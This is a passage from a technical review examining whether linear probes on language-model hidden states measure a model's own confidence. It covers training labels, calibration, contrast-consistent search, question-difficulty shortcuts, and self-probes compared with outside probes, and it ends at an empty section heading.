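| Ten sampled answers | One graded answer | Share right | Agreement |
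|---|---|---|---|
| All the same, and right | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All the same, and wrong | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Five right, five different wrong ones | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten different wrong ones | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When each training question has one graded answer, a probe applied after the model answers estimates the chance that the answer is correct. A probe applied before the model answers can learn at most the model's success rate on that question, and a single grade is a noisy measure of that rate.

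Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on the share of sampled answers that were right, which gives the probe the same success rate to estimate, with less noise. On factual questions, the extra samples may change little. In Simhi and colleagues' six samples per question, Llama-3.1-8B got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right every time and 31% wrong every time, leaving 3% in between, though they sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes answers less varied. With either label, a confident error gets a 0, so averaging over samples doesn't resolve the dilemma.

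Of the three labels, only agreement is high for a confident error, and it needs no answer key. Hager and colleagues describe how Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. Such a probe estimates how much the model's answers would vary, which is much closer to the model's own uncertainty than whether they are right. But agreement depends on how the researcher draws the samples. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer every time, however unsure it is. When Simhi and colleagues lowered the temperature for Mistral from 1 to 0.5, more of its errors counted as certain.

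A probe trained on agreement also loses the calibration that made probes attractive. In the second row of the table, it should output 1.0 even though the model is never right. For an overconfident model, a score can match the model's confidence or its accuracy, but not both. Sarfati and colleagues' probe, for instance, was better calibrated than their overconfident forecasting model, so it must have corrected the model's stated confidence, unless the model's internal confidence was lower than its stated confidence.

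### Where the number comes from

Even if the order of the scores comes from the language model, their scale may not. A linear probe finds a direction in the hidden states and fits a slope and an intercept, which depend on the labels, to turn a position along that direction into a probability.

Suppose a certain pattern in the hidden state is three times as common for right answers as for wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

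odds of being right, given the pattern = 3 × odds of being right in the training set

If 70% of the training answers were right, the odds before seeing the pattern are 7 to 3. The pattern triples them to 7 to 1, and a well-fitted probe outputs 7/8, or 0.88. If only 30% were right, the odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 9 to 7, and the probe outputs 9/16, or 0.56. The hidden state is identical in both cases. Changing the mix of questions moves the probe's intercept by 1.69, which shifts every sum by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same.

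Grading mistakes can narrow the range of confidence a probe outputs. If the grader mislabels one in ten correct answers and one in ten incorrect ones, a probe that would have output 0.88 learns to output 0.80, and it never outputs more than 0.9.

If the model had its own degree of confidence in this answer, that confidence could not be both 0.88 and 0.56. The pattern may come from the model, but the number depends partly on which questions the researcher chose. So good calibration on questions like those in the training set is weak evidence that the probe reads the model's confidence. Good calibration on a set with a very different share of right answers would be better evidence, because the probe's intercept would be wrong for that set unless the hidden state reflected the change.

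Hager and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a probe on easy questions, which the models got right more than 90% of the time, and applied it to hard ones. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 25% of the time. The probe still ranked the model's answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.69, but the probe's calibration error was 0.55. They conclude that a probe needs training data on which the model is uncertain, so they used a damaged copy of the model. They damaged the copy either by unlearning, which trains it to do worse on chosen questions, or by dropout in its attention layers. The next table shows how dropout changed the results for Llama when the probe scored finished answers.

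| Test questions | Probe trained on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (37% right) | Original model | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (37% right) | Copy with dropout | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| ARC-Easy (93% right) | Original model | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| ARC-Easy (93% right) | Copy with dropout | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The model under test is the same in every row. Training on the damaged copy cut the calibration error on hard questions by more than three quarters and roughly quadrupled it on easy ones, while the ranking got slightly worse on both, as one would expect if the probe's scale came largely from the grades it trained on. Dropout improved the Brier score in eleven of twelve comparisons on hard questions, but it raised AUROC in only six and lowered it in the other six. Hager and colleagues compare the effect to rescaling a probe's scores after training. They chose the amount of damage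 that made the probe's scores on easy questions vary most, and this choice also affects the final numbers.

The kind of failure in the training data also matters, as well as the share of wrong answers. The failures have to resemble those the probe will later be used to detect. Ambiguous or unanswerable questions also make a model fail, but Hager and colleagues found that training a probe on them did not help it detect uncertainty about hard questions.

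### Training without labels

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. One response is to train the probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Its premise is that if a model represents some statements as true, its representation should respect basic logic, so a statement and its negation should not both be represented as true.

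The method starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the hidden state at the end of each text and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

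averaged over all pairs. The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy it for every question, so the second term, the confidence term, rewards the probe for bringing one of the two close to 0. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, the pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and the pair 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.45.

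Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. If the method's probe finds what the model takes to be true, it could give a high score to a confident error that a correctness probe would score low. Labels did play a small part in the evaluation. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one.

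They expected few features other than truth to satisfy the loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, although the probe does not track whether answers are true. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, with a symmetrical version of the loss, replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p for any chosen set of questions leaves the loss of any trained probe unchanged.

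The proof shows that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that any of them are linear or that training will find them, so they also ran experiments. They had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead identified the random word every time. Since both texts in a pair end with the same random word, a probe that identifies the word can get a low loss only by detecting a combination of the word and the answer before it. Marks had found that linear probes can decode combinations of this kind, even ones with no obvious use to the model.

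In another experiment, each prompt included a review and a random opinion of it from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the opinion in the prompt matched the answer at the end. But they expect a similar problem for any method that relies on consistency, because a model that can simulate people's beliefs will represent many consistent sets of beliefs. A confidence score found this way might reflect the confidence of a character in the text.

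Later work suggests that logical consistency contributes little to the method's success. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B using each of the loss's two terms alone. On five data sets where the full method did well, average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and in well-built pairs the largest difference is often the one between true and false. On less tidy data, the result depended on the probe's random starting weights. For one data set, accuracy averaged 82% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The method therefore still relies on people to prepare its data, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it needs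 data sets with clear positive and negative cases.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a wider range of methods on data without these advantages. Some used no labels, and others used labels only from much easier tasks. None was reliable. When the texts were political claims, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the claim was true.

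One of their tests, which bears directly on confidence, mixed worked solutions to school mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer. A good confidence score should be near 1 for correct solutions, near 0 for incorrect ones and somewhere in between for the political statements. No method achieved this reliably. Contrast-consistent search is at a particular disadvantage because, among pairs of scores that add up to 1, its loss is highest for 0.5 and 0.5. Those are the scores it should give when the model treats neither statement as more likely to be true.

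## Whether the score concerns this model or only the question

Nearly every language model can name the capital of France, and many small ones fail at competition mathematics. A probe that detects only how hard a question is can therefore predict a model's results fairly well without any information about that model. Premise 4 of the argument is that the information in the hidden state concerns what this particular model can and cannot answer, not just how difficult the question is.

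A probe of unlimited complexity could predict one model's results even from another model's hidden states. Researchers therefore test whether a simple probe predicts a model's results better from that model's own hidden states than from obvious features of the question or from a different model's hidden states. A probe on the model's own hidden states is a self-probe, and one that predicts the same results from another model's hidden states is an outside probe.

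### How far the question alone goes

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well one can predict Llama-3-8B's results without access to Llama. They gave each question to a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a single vector, and trained a classifier to predict from the vector whether Llama would answer correctly. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama, so it can hold few facts. The classifier's AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

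Some of this success came from the form of the question. In the trivia set Mintaka, Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a number as the answer. Subject matter also helped, since Llama was nearly always right on some subjects and nearly always wrong on others. Faulty answer keys contributed too. In the set ParaRel, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe trained on such grades can learn to give a low score to any question about a person's field of work, whether or not the model can name that person's field correctly.

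Seo and colleagues then trained a probe on Llama's own hidden states, taken before the answer, and repeated both tests using test subjects that did not appear in training. For Mintaka, they also removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Questions | Sentence encoder | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
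| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (descriptions of people and things) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Llama's hidden states did better than a tiny encoder every time, but much of the score was available without them. On ParaRel, they reached an AUROC of 0.89, and the encoder reached 0.83. With new subjects, their lead roughly doubled on ParaRel and roughly halved on Explain, so removing the shortcuts had no consistent effect on it.

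Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's score from the probe's and treat the remainder as the model's self-awareness. This assumes that AUROC is the sum of a part from the question and a part from the model, which it may not be. If Llama had an internal sign that it is bad at history, and the encoder could tell which questions are about history, the overlap would be attributed to the question and the remainder would be too small. The remainder could also be too large. A model with eight billion parameters understands questions better than a tiny encoder does, so some of the probe's higher score may come from a better estimate of how hard a question is for anyone.

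Language models' hidden states do contain information about how difficult a question is in general. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes to predict how difficult people find problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, and the best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings. For school mathematics problems whose ratings came from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained probes for both targets on the same hidden states, taken before the model produced any output. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.87 for human difficulty and between 0.40 and 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Some of the contrast may be noise, since success rates are hard to measure from a few attempts. But the signal of general difficulty is strong, and training will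 make a correctness probe use it if difficulty predicts the grades.

Dates can inflate a probe's score in the same way. Models have little information about events after their training data ends. If a test set mixes easy questions about earlier years with questions about later ones, a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To control for this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds obscure questions about earlier years, which the model also tends to get wrong. It counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms a classifier given the prompt's year, subject, length and keywords.

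### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, because a score that depends only on the question will be the same for both attempts.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used this to split AUROC in two. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs. If λ is the share of those pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

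AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

where the first term covers pairs that share a question and the second covers the rest. A score that depends only on the question ties on every pair within a question, so its AUROC_within is exactly 0.5. Many studies collect one answer per question. In that case λ is 0, and however high the AUROC is, it cannot by itself show that the probe detected anything except which question it was looking at.

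The between-problem part can be very high. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. The score uses neither the solution nor the wording of the problem, and for 92% of the problems it was based on only one other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported for probes on reasoning models.

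Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's working. The data were 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, all from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but only 0.496, about chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. A new probe, trained on hidden states from which Bulut had subtracted each problem's average, did slightly better than chance after 32 tokens, at 0.556. When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each problem, the early signal was concentrated in three of them. In two of those, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had sometimes answered with hardly any working.

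*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer difference between attempts. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it artificial logic questions and probed the hidden states up to the 48th token of its working, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. On a first set of about 600 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens.

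Difficulty accounted for much of that lead. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no improvement.

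Among 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), which the question's difficulty cannot explain. But the text written so far can also differ between attempts, and a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the first 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the same pairs. Timing also seems to matter, because in a larger group of 237 pairs, where the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion first, the probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where it did and 52% of the others. Both the probe and the text classifier may be detecting that the model is moving quickly to a conclusion. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on school mathematics problems and 57% on another version of Ouro, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance.

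For premise 4, the within-question test leaves out too much. If a model's hidden state marked that it had never learned anything about Kiel, the mark would be the same on every attempt at a question about Kiel, and the test would discard it along with the question's general difficulty. Bulut measured difficulty by one model's success rate, which also mixes how hard the problem is for models in general with what that model happens to be good at, and separating the two requires a second model.

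### Predicting another model's answers

In an early comparison, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training texts, and taught each to output P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. A alone answered 650 trivia questions correctly, and B alone answered 826. Each model was a little more confident about the questions that it alone got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own 650 questions and 0.408 on B's 826, while B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's.

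That result could have come from the labels. A had trained on A's grades, so it may simply have learned which topics A does well on, as any outsider with the same grades could. In a second experiment they kept the grades fixed and changed the model that learned from them. Only B had an advantage in predicting itself. For B's results, training that started from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 when it started from A. For A's results, both starting models gave 0.863.

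Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors were also given the model's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers.

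The question-only figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama's average score on MMLU is 78.3%, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer from Llama would be about as accurate as either model. Two predictors that have learned little will also be equally accurate.

They also found that one predictor can serve many models. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including itself, giving it both the question and the answer. This general predictor had an AUROC of 0.867 on Qwen3-8B's own answers, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on those answers. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The general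 predictor thus did no worse on other models than on itself, and its performance depended little on being told which model had answered.

This shows that an accurate score does not require access to the model being judged. It doesn't show that such access is useless, because neither case compared a predictor with access to one without it. Both predictors that judged Qwen3-8B's answers were built from Qwen3-8B. Both that judged Phi's answers were also copies of Qwen3-8B, and they used the text of those answers, not Phi's hidden states. Also, when a predictor is given the answers, much of its task is checking facts, which another model with the relevant knowledge can do.

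A probe can also use the hidden states of a model that did not write the response. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, studied models that answer from documents supplied with the question, and tried to detect responses containing claims that the documents do not support. Earlier probes for this task had used the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. Rathmayr and colleagues instead gave the documents, the question and the finished response to a separate model, the observer, and trained a linear probe on its hidden states. Across four observers, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. A single probe worked for responses from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot obtain. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

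Detecting unsupported text is a different task from predicting whether a model will be right. Whether a response is supported depends only on the response and the documents, and the observer has both in full. A supported response can also be false because the document is wrong, and an unsupported one can be true. In Rathmayr and colleagues' data, probes on the observers had an AUROC of only about 0.52 at the last token before the response began, when there was nothing yet to compare with the documents. A probe trained to predict correctness before the answer has to work from that position. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the writers' own hidden states under the same conditions, so their result does not show whether the writer has an advantage over the observer.

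Part of their score also comes from differences between the models, just as part of Bulut's came from differences between problems. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 56%, so a probe scores higher if it can tell which of the two wrote a response. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 over all responses, but averaged 0.857 when computed separately for each model's responses.

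### Where two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared self-probes with outside probes. They tested three open models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on three sets of questions that test recall of facts (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Each model answered every question, always choosing its most probable next token. For each model, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether its answer would be graded correct, using the hidden state at the question's last token. The self-probe used the model's own hidden states, and the outside probes used those of the other two models or of an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors but does not answer questions. The researchers repeated this at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers.

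They describe a hidden state as having a public part and a private part. The public part covers features of the question that any competent model can register, such as its subject. The private part covers states of this model that affect its success, such as whether it retrieved a fact. If only the public part matters, a probe that reads another model's hidden states should predict this model's success as well as a probe that reads its own, and better if the other model represents questions more fully.

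On the full test sets, self-probes, which read a model's own hidden states, and outside probes, which read another model's, predicted the model's correctness about equally well. In factual recall, only Gemma's self-probe reliably beat the best outside probe, by about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so Gemma seems to represent questions better in general. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage for any model.

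Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a private signal. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If each model gets half the questions right and the two agree on 80% of them, an outside probe that detects only whether the outside model will be right has an AUROC of 0.80 for the other model, even though it has no information about that model. An outside probe can therefore match a self-probe by using the outside model's private signal as a stand-in.

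To prevent the outside model's correctness from standing in for that of the model being predicted, the researchers tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on this subset, because an outside probe could then have learned to reverse the outside model's signal. The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe on the subset. The results come from a repeat of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as an outside source. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

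| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

On factual questions, the self-probes now had an advantage in almost every case. For the three original models, it was significant in all nine combinations of model and question set, and small nonlinear probes gave the same result. In mathematics there was still no advantage. The larger model showed the advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka, and only on HotpotQA was it significant when the comparison used each probe's best layer instead of the average.

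Ashuach and colleagues also express the advantage as the share it closes of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score:

gap closed = (self − outside) / (1 − outside)

On factual questions, the self-probe typically closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8% of that gap, so the outside probe's AUROC must have been about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53. Averaged over layers, a probe of Gemma's own hidden states was only slightly better than chance on questions that separate the models. On the full test set, the outside probe scored about 0.73 and the self-probe about 0.75. Outside probes can also detect most of what a self-probe detects on an ordinary test set.

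### Whether the subset handicaps the outside probe

The outside probe faces an unusual difficulty on these questions. Whenever the outside model is right, the model being predicted is wrong, and the reverse. Any score therefore satisfies

AUROC for the predicted model = 1 − AUROC for the outside model

If an outside probe's score reflects the outside model's own success at all, its AUROC is pushed below 0.5. On the full test set, the same tendency had raised its AUROC because the models usually agree.

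A self-probe can therefore outperform an outside probe without detecting a private signal. Suppose Llama's hidden states hold only general difficulty, which doesn't indicate which of the two models succeeded, so Llama's self-probe has an AUROC of 0.50 on the subset. Suppose Gemma's hidden states also hold a faint sign of Gemma's own success, and the outside probe's score ranks Gemma's right answers above its wrong ones 53% of the time. The outside probe then has an AUROC of 0.47 for Llama. The self-probe's AUROC is 0.03 higher, an advantage as large as most of those in the table.

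Some of the published figures look like this. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the self-probe scored about 0.50 and the best outside probe about 0.48, so the self-probe's advantage consists mainly of the outside probe doing worse than chance. Averaging over layers makes this more likely because it includes early layers that hold little useful information. At their best layers, the self-probes scored between about 0.53 and 0.61 on factual questions. Even those scores need not come from a private signal. If Llama is better than Gemma on American geography and worse on German geography, a probe can learn this from Llama's grades and the topic of the question.

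However, the handicap depends on a difference between the two models' hidden states. If both made exactly the same information available to a linear probe, the self-probe and the outside probe would learn to give the same scores and would have the same AUROC on any subset, however the researchers had chosen it. An outside probe falls behind because its scores track the outside model's successes more closely than the self-probe's scores do, so the outside model's hidden states must carry information specific to that model. The handicap is therefore a sign of a private signal, though the signal may be about the outside model rather than the model being tested.

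The design helps settle which model has a private signal, because each model takes both roles. Ashuach and colleagues report that self-probes did better for every pair of models on factual questions. If two of the three models had no private signal, neither would have an advantage or a handicap when paired with the other, so at most one model can lack such a signal. This reasoning assumes that the two effects add up, and it ignores differences in how well each model represents the question. Those differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemma's hidden states were usually the best outside source on the full factual sets but still did worse than the other models' own hidden states on the subset.

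Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that questions on which models disagree are harder and might favour self-probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell much further. But reversed results would also make the outside probes' performance fall further, so this reply doesn't answer the objection about the handicap.

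The mathematical questions are more helpful here. An outside model's results are reversed on those too, yet its probe did no worse than the self-probe. So selecting questions by disagreement does not produce an advantage automatically. If neither model's hidden states carry much about its own success in mathematics, there is nothing for the selection to reverse. (The evidence from GSM1K is thin, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions. The MATH subsets had more than 2,500.)

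Comparing with the embedding model avoids this problem, because that model produces no answers and so has no results to reverse. On the full factual sets, self-probes did slightly better than probes on the embedding model. The difference could come from a weak private signal, or from the embedding model representing the questions less fully.

A better test would keep all the questions, so that none were selected by their results. It could use conditional probing, a method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues that compares a baseline with the baseline plus a hidden state. One probe would receive only the outside model's hidden state, and the other would receive both that state and the predicted model's own. Both probes could use general difficulty and the outside model's signal, so any improvement from adding the predicted model's hidden state would come from information that the outside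 model did not supply in usable form.

### Recalling facts and working things out

Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage of self-probes on factual questions depends on the layer. In the early layers, self-probes did no better than outside probes on the disagreement subset, and sometimes slightly worse. They became reliably better around layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two fifths of the way through the models, and their advantage grew towards the later layers. On MATH the difference stayed near zero at every layer, and on GSM1K the outside probes were ahead at most layers.

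We would expect this layer pattern if the private signal came from looking up stored facts. Early layers mostly register the words of the question, which are the same for every model, while later layers draw on memorised facts, which depend on the model's training data. Cheang and colleagues' work on how models recall facts about people also points to the middle layers, where information passes from the name to the end of the prompt. The pattern doesn't resolve the doubt about the handicap, though, because an outside model's own lookup would develop at the same depths, and so would any disadvantage it caused.

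Ashuach and colleagues conclude from the lack of an advantage in mathematics that difficulty there depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Timing may also matter, because their probes used the hidden state at the end of the question. Factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the model was about to give the answer. In mathematics it could first write up to 2,048 tokens of working, and the hidden state may not yet have indicated, in a form a linear probe could use, whether the model would make a mistake. A private signal might appear only after the working has begun. Kirin's comparison of two answers to the same question tested for one at that later stage, but a classifier given only the text did as well as the probe.

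It is still uncertain what the signal for factual recall consists of. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses …". They then trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' lead over chance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. The model had not been asked the question, so the probes could not have been detecting doubt about a particular answer. They may have detected how familiar the model is with the people and places mentioned.

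Familiarity can satisfy premise 4 because it can be specific to a model. One model may have seen a name thousands of times in training and another only twice. But familiarity is a property of names, and a model can be very familiar with Napoleon and still be unable to answer what he ate for breakfast at Austerlitz. If a self-probe relied on familiarity, its score for that question would concern this model, but it would be high even if the model's confidence in its answer were low.

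## Whether the model's own output already carries the score

A language model's last layer is itself a linear readout of the hidden state, so its output is a benchmark for how much the model extracts without a probe.

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and **h** is the final hidden state at its last token. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of **h**. The output margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

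m = **u**·**h**

where **u** is the weights for YES minus the weights for NO. If the model may only choose between these two words, the probability of YES is sigmoid(m). This is the formula for a linear probe, with **u** in place of the fitted weights and a constant of zero. The model answers YES if m is positive and NO if it is negative.

Both steps can only lose information. Many different hidden states have the same margin, and all positive margins produce the same answer. For any label V, such as whether a statement is true, the data-processing inequality gives

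I(V; answer) ≤ I(V; m) ≤ I(V; **h**)

Suppose two true statements have margins of 6 and 5, and two false ones have margins of 4 and 3. The model answers YES to all four, so its answers don't show which statements are true. The margins are still higher for the true statements than for the false ones, and raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer right.

The inequality applies to the best possible predictors at the final layer. A linear probe at an earlier layer can do worse than the margin, because the margin benefits from the later layers' processing.

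### Claims that models know more than they show

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal notion of truth to continue a text sensibly. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that people used to believe this. They trained a small neural network on hidden states to label statements as true or false, and tested it on topics left out of its training data. Its accuracy was 71% with hidden states from OPT-6.7b and 83% with those from LLAMA2-7b. When they instead prompted OPT with a few labelled statements and a new one to label, its accuracy was about 54%.

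OPT leaned towards "true", so the researchers divided its probability of "true" by that of "false" and counted a statement as true if the ratio was above average. The 54% includes this correction, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain it. But OPT-6.7b was an early model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, and it may not have connected the words "true" and "false" with the task. The probe's threshold also needed adjusting. On sentences that OPT had written, a probe on the last layer was right 62% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 71% of the time with a threshold of about 0.87.

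Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, improved the probes by choosing a better token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", they probed the hidden state at "Hartford" instead of at the end of the sentence. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of the best of several scores from the model's output, which included the probabilities of the answer's tokens and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when it judges its own answer.

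| Questions | Mistral-7B, output | Mistral-7B, probe | Llama-3-8B, output | Llama-3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Winobias | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe's lead is largest on Winobias, a set of questions about whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that fit or defy gender stereotypes. A probe may do well there just by detecting the sentences that defy a stereotype, if those are the ones the model gets wrong. Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, most on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

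*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines the claim formally. It pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, and measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some score that uses its internal states does clearly better than every score that uses only its output probabilities. For about 1,700 questions, the researchers drew 1,000 answers each from three open models and compared a linear probe with three output scores. The probe's result was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

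This evidence is stronger than an ordinary AUROC in one respect. It compares only answers to the same question, so neither the question's difficulty nor a badly placed threshold can produce the gap. But the probe was trained on graded answers to other questions of the same four types, whereas the output scores were not fitted to anything. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, while P(True) ranked five of the eight right-wrong pairs correctly. The probe could have done this by learning that a manufacturer's name often appears in the name of its product. Its scores for the two right answers were also only 0.465 and 0.080. Both are below 0.5, so treating them as probabilities would mean classing both answers as wrong.

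Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already pointed out that comparing a trained probe with an untrained output is uneven. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two question sets and lost by 1.7 on a third. They also found that the probes' advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases where a probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare, except on one question set.

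### A model that always answers YES

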